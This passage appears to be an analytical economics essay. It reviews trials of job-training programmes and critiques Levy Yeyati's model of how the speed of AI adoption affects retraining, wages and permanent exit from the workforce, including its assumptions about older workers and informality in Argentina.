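David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, drew a gloomier conclusion from similar evidence. In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), he argued that many of these programmes achieve much less than their supporters believe. His World Bank blog post, *The Iron Law of ALMPs*, sums up the finding that for every 100 people offered a programme, perhaps two get jobs as a result. Across nine trials of vocational training, employment rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, at a cost of $17,000–60,000 for each additional person in work.

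Much of McKenzie's disagreement with Levy Yeyati comes from how they express the results. The 6.7% employment gain in Levy Yeyati's review is relative to the comparison group. If 50 of every 100 untrained people have a job, a 6.7% gain means that about 53 of every 100 trained people do. Training 100 people at $1,500 each would cost $150,000 and put three or four more people into work, at about $45,000 per additional job. That falls within McKenzie's range, although the comparison is loose because the review adjusts its dollar figures for local prices. The median earnings gain McKenzie found was 11%, higher than the 7.7% in Levy Yeyati's review, but it came to only $19 a month.

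To see how long such a gain has to last, suppose a trainee would otherwise earn $400 a month and the course costs $1,500.

- A 7.7% gain is worth $30.80 a month, or about $370 a year. It covers the cost of the course in just over four years, or in about four years and eight months if future income is discounted by 5% a year.
- For someone who would otherwise earn $150 a month, the gain is only $11.55 a month. The course then takes almost 11 years to pay for itself, or 16 with discounting.
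- A trainee who gave up a $400-a-month job for 5.4 months would also lose about $2,150 in pay. Including that loss, the gain has to last nearly ten years, even without discounting.

These periods are somewhat too long, because the 7.7% is an average that includes people who never took up their place, while the $1,500 is the cost per person who did. Even so, real programmes have similar payback periods. The Ugandan training cost $470 and raised earnings by $6.10 a month, so it would take about six and a half years to break even. A programme in Côte d'Ivoire that cost $2,045 and raised earnings by $16.20 a month would take more than ten.

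Participants in Colombia's Jóvenes en Acción, which combined classes with work placements, were still 3.8 percentage points more likely to hold a formal job up to a decade later. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no sign that effects fade after the first year, although only 28 of their estimates came from four years or more after a programme ended. However, these workers used their skills before generative AI. A retrained bookkeeper needs the new occupation to survive for at least four years, or more than ten if wages are low.

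Newer trials have made McKenzie somewhat more optimistic. Carranza and McKenzie cite an analysis in which Agarwal and Mani added 14 recent studies to McKenzie's original nine and found average gains of 4 percentage points in employment and 8.2% in earnings. Large government programmes did worse. Among five that trained at least 5,000 people a year, the employment gain was 2 points or less, except among Colombian women. Teaching quality is hard to maintain at that size, and thousands of graduates with the same skill may compete for the same few jobs. A job would count as a success in a trial even if the trainee had taken it from somebody else.

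Carranza and McKenzie suspect that the main obstacle in many places is a shortage of jobs, especially good ones, and that helping firms grow should come first. Their view fits Levy Yeyati's findings on growth and unemployment. A shortage of jobs would also limit what his training proposals could achieve in Argentina, where formal private employment was already shrinking before generative AI arrived.

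The most optimistic recent account is the World Bank's *What Works for Work* (2026), which reports that the best programmes achieve four to five times the average gain. Carranza and co-authors drew on more than a hundred successful programmes and reforms. These show how much is possible, but nobody can tell which features caused the success without comparing them with failures.

The American programmes that Hanson describes select disadvantaged people who pass tests of mathematics, language and motivation, train them at length for jobs in growing local industries, and help them find work. In randomized trials, participants' hourly wages rose by 15–30%, and the gains lasted up to five years. The results were often much weaker when other organisations copied the programmes or ran them on a larger scale. Hanson therefore wants future trials to compare training providers as well as trainees.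 Such trials could test Levy Yeyati's suggestion that the unexplained differences between programmes are partly due to the know-how of the people who run them.

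## Why retraining may fail when AI is adopted quickly

The trials took place in mostly stable labour markets, so they cannot show what would happen if a third of the workforce needed new occupations within a few years. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (February 2026), Levy Yeyati uses a mathematical model to study that question. He keeps the final amount of automation the same and changes only how quickly it arrives.

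### How workers move through the model

In the model, everyone starts out employed, either in a routine job that AI will eventually take over or in a non-routine job that AI won't. Workers who lose routine jobs join a queue to retrain and look for work. Routine jobs never come back, so workers can leave the queue only by finding non-routine work or by leaving the workforce for good.

Automation follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. The share of the workforce that loses its job each year is

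*Φ = ī × κ × a(1 − a)*

where *ī* is the share of tasks that AI will finally take over, *κ* is adoption speed, and *a* is how much of that automation has already happened, from 0 to 1. The product *a*(1 − *a*) reaches its maximum of a quarter at the halfway point, so yearly displacement peaks at *īκ*/4. Doubling the speed doubles the peak but leaves the total unchanged. At a speed of 0.15, automation takes 29 years to go from 10% to 90% complete. At 1.00 it takes a little over four.

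Three equations then give the yearly change in the number of people in the queue (*U*), in non-routine work (*N*) and out of the labour force for good (*D*).

- **Queue:** *dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ)U*. Newly displaced workers join, while others leave by retraining or giving up.
- **Non-routine work:** *dN/dt = ρU*. People who retrain successfully move into these jobs.
- **Permanent exit:** *dD/dt = μU*. People who give up never return.

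Levy Yeyati's retraining capacity, *ρ*, includes courses, job-search help, general education, employment rules and how easily people can move. At a capacity of 0.20, a worker who never gave up would wait five years on average for new work.

The rate of giving up, *μ*, depends on crowding and pay:

*μ = μ₀ + α₁q − α₂w*, but never less than zero

Crowding, *q = Φ/(ρU)*, is the number of people joining the queue divided by the number the system retrains. The wage in non-routine work, *w*, falls as retrained workers arrive, because the baseline model has no new tasks for them and firms take on extra people only at lower pay. Each person who retrains therefore makes retraining slightly less attractive to everyone still waiting. Firms have no reason to consider this effect, or the crowding of the queue, when deciding when to automate. Levy Yeyati concludes that firms left to themselves will adopt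 AI faster than is good for society.

### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over 35% of tasks and retraining capacity is 0.20. Displacement peaks at about 1.3% of the workforce per year under slow adoption (0.35 × 0.15 ÷ 4) and 8.75% under fast adoption (0.35 × 1.00 ÷ 4).

| | Slow adoption (0.15) | Fast adoption (1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly displacement | 1.3% | 8.75% |
| Year of the peak | 20 | 3 |
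| Long-run participation | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Long-run non-routine employment | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Long-run non-routine wage (start = 100) | 79.6 | 84.6 |

The same number of people lose their jobs under fast adoption as under slow adoption, but more than two in five of them give up when adoption is fast, compared with about one in five when it is slow.

Fast adoption sends retrained workers into non-routine jobs sooner, which pushes pay down, and wages stay lower than under slow adoption for about 33 years. After that, wages are higher under fast adoption because the workers who gave up are not competing for jobs. Average wages would be a poor guide to how well such a transition had gone, because they leave out the people who lost most.

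Fast and slow adoption differ much less in total pay than in participation. Cumulative earnings from non-routine work are higher under fast adoption until year 76, and after a century slow adoption is ahead by only 0.7%. This comparison somewhat understates earnings under slow adoption, because it leaves out the wages of routine workers who keep their jobs for longer. Even so, the case against fast adoption rests mostly on the harm that Levy Yeyati attaches to permanent exit.

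### What makes people give up

Levy Yeyati describes workers who lose heart as the queue lengthens and wages fall, but his equations work a little differently. Multiplying the rate of giving up by the number of people waiting gives the number who give up each year. With the example's values and the starting wage, this is

*0.6 × newly displaced workers − 0.13 × workers already waiting*

If 5% of the workforce loses its job in a year when 4% is already waiting, about 2.5% gives up. If 10% is already waiting, only 1.7% does. A sudden rush of arrivals makes people give up, but a long existing queue reduces the number who do.

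This odd result follows from the definition of capacity. The number of people who retrain each year is *ρU*, so it doubles when the queue doubles, and each person's chance of success stays the same. Real training systems have limited teachers and workshops, and employers have limited vacancies. In his follow-up paper, Levy Yeyati acknowledges that his crowding measure need not rise with the number of unemployed people. If places were limited, fast adoption would probably do more damage than the example suggests.

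Falling wages matter less than his description implies. When AI is adopted quickly, nearly everyone who gives up does so in the first five or six years, before there are enough retrained workers to lower pay much.

### What governments should do

Levy Yeyati finds the best adoption speed by weighing earlier gains in output against unemployment and permanent exit from the workforce. In his illustrative calculation, the best speed is 0.36, at which automation takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% complete. Even at that speed, 10.7% of the workforce leaves permanently. That is more than under the slow adoption in the table, but going slower would delay the gains in output.

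Governments could slow adoption through liability rules, industry-specific standards and the timing of their own purchases, but Levy Yeyati also wants them to build retraining capacity and then let adoption accelerate. In the model, the best speed of adoption rises with retraining capacity, because a country that moves people into new work quickly can cope with more displacement. This differs from the usual case for protecting workers by holding technology back, and it gives governments that want the productivity gains a reason to pay for training.

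Retraining capacity has to be ready before displacement peaks, which happens in year three under fast adoption. That leaves little time to hire teachers and design courses after layoffs begin. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, where most programmes start only after an employer gives notice of layoffs. It also advises against retraining displaced workers as software engineers. A former paralegal who knows contract law could, for example, check an AI agent's drafts and would only need to learn the tool. Moves like this would shorten retraining and use the practical knowledge that Levy Yeyati values.

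He also wants governments to subsidise retraining inside firms, through tax incentives, credits for keeping staff or rules that make employers share the cost. Workers who move to another job with the same employer never join the public queue. If firms retrained 40% of the people they displaced, the peak inflow under fast adoption would fall from 8.75% to 5.25% of the workforce. The proposal is sensible, but the model leaves out that some firms would collect the subsidy for workers they meant to keep anyway, and that redeployed workers still compete for non-routine jobs and so lower wages as other retrained workers do.

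In Latin America, the subsidy might also miss many of the people who need it. According to the OECD's *Voices of change*, larger firms and individual workers are leading the region in adopting generative AI, while smaller firms lack the capacity. Most training is uncoordinated and left to individuals.

### Older workers

*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) divides displaced workers into two age groups. Older workers retrain at 60% of the younger group's rate, so at a capacity of 0.20 they would wait more than eight years on average instead of five. They are also more likely to give up at any level of crowding and pay. As the workforce ages, more workers therefore leave it permanently even if the training system stays the same, and fast adoption makes the difference larger.

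His evidence for these assumptions comes mostly from rich countries. Displaced workers over 55 have re-employment rates 20–30 percentage points below those of mid-career workers, and they stay unemployed about twice as long. Across the OECD, a third of people aged 60–65 take part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25–44. These figures fill part of the gap left by the randomized trials, but they do not show how much a good course would help a 55-year-old.

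The best adoption speed falls from 0.36 to about 0.28 in the main example, partly because of a value judgment. Levy Yeyati counts each year of an older worker's permanent exit as a 50% greater loss than a younger worker's. The opposite weighting would be easy to defend over a lifetime, since someone who leaves at 58 loses far fewer working years than someone who leaves at 35. The model omits retirement, so it cannot account for this. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives a best speed of 0.28 when 55% of displaced workers are young but 0.263 when 75% are, while a chart shows 0.35 for the younger workforce. In both the text and the chart, a younger workforce can tolerate faster adoption, but the exact speeds deserve little weight.

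Early evidence on AI seems to point the other way, because beginners have had the most trouble finding work. Levy Yeyati cites an analysis by Peng of Goldman Sachs, which found that the unemployment gap between Americans under 30 and those aged 31–50 has widened by about 0.6 percentage points since generative AI spread. He argues that both patterns can hold, because young people may lose jobs first while older workers who lose theirs later are less likely to find another.

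Under the same cost weights, additional retraining capacity is worth more in an older society, even though older workers retrain less successfully. But an older society also has less money to spend on it. The OECD expects age-related spending to rise by more than 6% of GDP in its average member country by 2060, and training budgets may be among the easier ones to cut.

Pensions also affect the cost of leaving work permanently. In his April 2026 interview with El Cronista, Levy Yeyati recalled proposing about 15 years earlier that Argentina replace contributory pensions with a universal allowance for older people, as in New Zealand. The allowance would protect someone who stopped contributing at 55, although he did not design it for displaced workers.

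### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Levy Yeyati illustrates his model with values he chose and has not estimated it from any country's history. Based on surveys of firms, he considers adoption speeds of 0.3 to 0.6 plausible, but the example's slow and fast cases both fall outside that range. The equations imply that about 10% of the workforce exits permanently at a speed of 0.3 and about 13% at 0.6, a gap of three percentage points, compared with eight in the example.

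The claim that markets adopt AI too fast depends even more on the chosen values. Levy Yeyati sets the market's speed at 0.90, which is also outside his range. If the true speed were 0.3, firms would be adopting AI slightly more slowly than his best speed of 0.36. He also sets the cost of permanent exit so that the model reproduces a gap between the market's speed and the best one, so the size of that gap is not evidence that the market is too fast.

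Automation raises output, which should increase demand for non-routine workers and support their wages. Levy Yeyati leaves this effect out of his baseline and acknowledges that doing so overstates both permanent exit and the case for intervention. He defends the omission as reasonable early on, when AI accounts for a small share of income. But his charts cover a century, and that defense becomes less convincing as automation nears completion.

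The baseline model also contains no new kinds of work. Levy Yeyati adds them in an extension, where creating new tasks faster supports wages, reduces permanent exit and allows faster AI adoption. There must also be enough new tasks to employ the people who retrain. Some workers would still give up because of crowding.

The model also assumes, too optimistically, that non-routine jobs remain safe from AI throughout the century. Levy Yeyati argues elsewhere that AI is taking over professional work and may take the new jobs as well. A displaced clerk who retrains as a programmer or a paralegal might therefore have to join the queue a second time, but the model has no path back from non-routine work.

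The model also has no new generations. People who give up in year five still count as absent in year 100, though by then they would all be long past retirement age and younger people would have replaced them. The eight-point gap in participation would therefore not last forever, even though a worker's exit may be permanent. Levy Yeyati gives later years less weight, which limits the error, but at his discount rate of 4%, about 30% of the weight still falls after year 30.

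### Can training raise capacity enough?

Permanent exit is very sensitive to retraining capacity. The example sets capacity at 0.20, the bottom of a plausible range that extends to 0.50. Raising it to 0.35, with everything else unchanged, would cut permanent exit at an adoption speed of 1.00 from almost 15% of the workforce to about 6%. That is lower than under slow adoption in the original example, so better institutions could matter more than slower technology.

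But the trials give little reason to think that training alone could raise capacity from 0.20 to 0.35. In the model, that increase would raise the share of people in the queue who find new work within a year from about 18% to about 30%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, if nobody gave up. McKenzie's review and its update found that training raised employment by only two to four points on average. The comparison is rough, because the trials measured who had a job at a given date and not how fast people left a queue, but the gap is large.

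Levy Yeyati also assumes that retraining capacity stays the same however high unemployment rises, but his own review of trials suggests that vocational training helps less when unemployment is higher. In the review, the effect of training falls by an estimated 3% of the comparison group's average for each extra percentage point of unemployment. In the worked example, unemployment peaks at roughly 5% under slow adoption and 10% under fast adoption. The extra five points would reduce the effect by 15% of that average, which is more than the typical gain. A pattern across different programmes can't support so exact a forecast, and the evidence on recessions is mixed. But if the result holds, capacity would shrink when the most people needed it, and fast adoption would cause more permanent exit than the model predicts.

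### Permanent exit and informality in Argentina

Most of the plausible ranges come from OECD data or studies of rich countries. The model also treats people who move into informal work as having left the labour force for good. In Argentina, the household survey would still count a bank clerk as employed if she lost her formal job and began selling food from home. Rapid automation might therefore increase informality there, with little change in participation. Part of the harm would be the same, because she would lose social insurance and probably some income. But informal work may also let people earn something while they retrain, and some would later return to formal jobs.

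The economists Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodríguez Repeti treat informal work as a job in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*. They model an economy in which about half the workforce is informal and firms import AI from abroad. Many formal workers move into the informal sector if AI replaces them, while formal employment grows if AI complements them. The model probably makes switching sectors too easy, since workers move freely between the two and earn the same wage in both. A model suited to Argentina would need both Levy Yeyati's queue and an informal sector that people can enter and leave.

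### Other models and the evidence so far

*Too Fast to Adjust* has had little direct response, and the EconPapers catalogue listed no citations of it in May 2026, but related work tests parts of Levy Yeyati's argument.

*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, contrasts most sharply with Levy Yeyati's argument. They estimate their model from data and find that AI and labour strongly complement each other. They then simulate extreme changes over 20 years, including a 90% fall in the cost of adopting AI and a ninefold increase in the work exposed to it. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%, because workers retrain and remain useful both in production and in generating data for AI. These results seriously challenge Levy Yeyati's assumption that AI mainly replaces routine workers. However, low unemployment does not rule out workers leaving the labour force permanently, because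 people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Similarly, in Levy Yeyati's model, the queue eventually empties regardless of how many people have given up.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) supports his concern with timing, but for a different reason. Adoption follows the same kind of S-shaped curve, and the damage comes partly because displaced workers lose income and spend less. The depth of the slump depends on how quickly governments respond. More training places alone would not restore that spending, so income support might have to come first.

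The available data do not yet show whether AI is being adopted too quickly for retraining to work. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, judges that AI's effect on total employment is probably still small, though adoption by firms has accelerated unevenly. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that 17% of businesses used AI in December 2025 and warns that it may spread faster than earlier technologies, leaving workers less time to adapt. A firm that uses AI has not necessarily automated anyone's job, so this share is a poor measure of adoption speed in Levy Yeyati's sense. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that experts also disagree about how fast AI will spread and how fast new jobs will appear, but thinks governments should begin preparing now.

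Levy Yeyati proposes testing his model by comparing countries, but leaves that work for later papers. If the model is right, participation should fall earlier and more steeply where adoption is fast and many jobs are routine, unless the country has expanded retraining. The comparison will be difficult because countries that adopt AI quickly may also differ in their schools, industries and age structure.

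*The Capability Transfer* (2026) suggests a narrower test, using the wages of displaced workers who find new jobs. If a crowded labour market is holding their pay down, it should affect everyone laid off in the same place and occupation similarly. If AI has made their skills less valuable by recording what they know, pay should be lowest for people whose former employers recorded the most expertise. More retraining capacity would help with crowding, but it would do much less for workers whose practical knowledge had lost its value.
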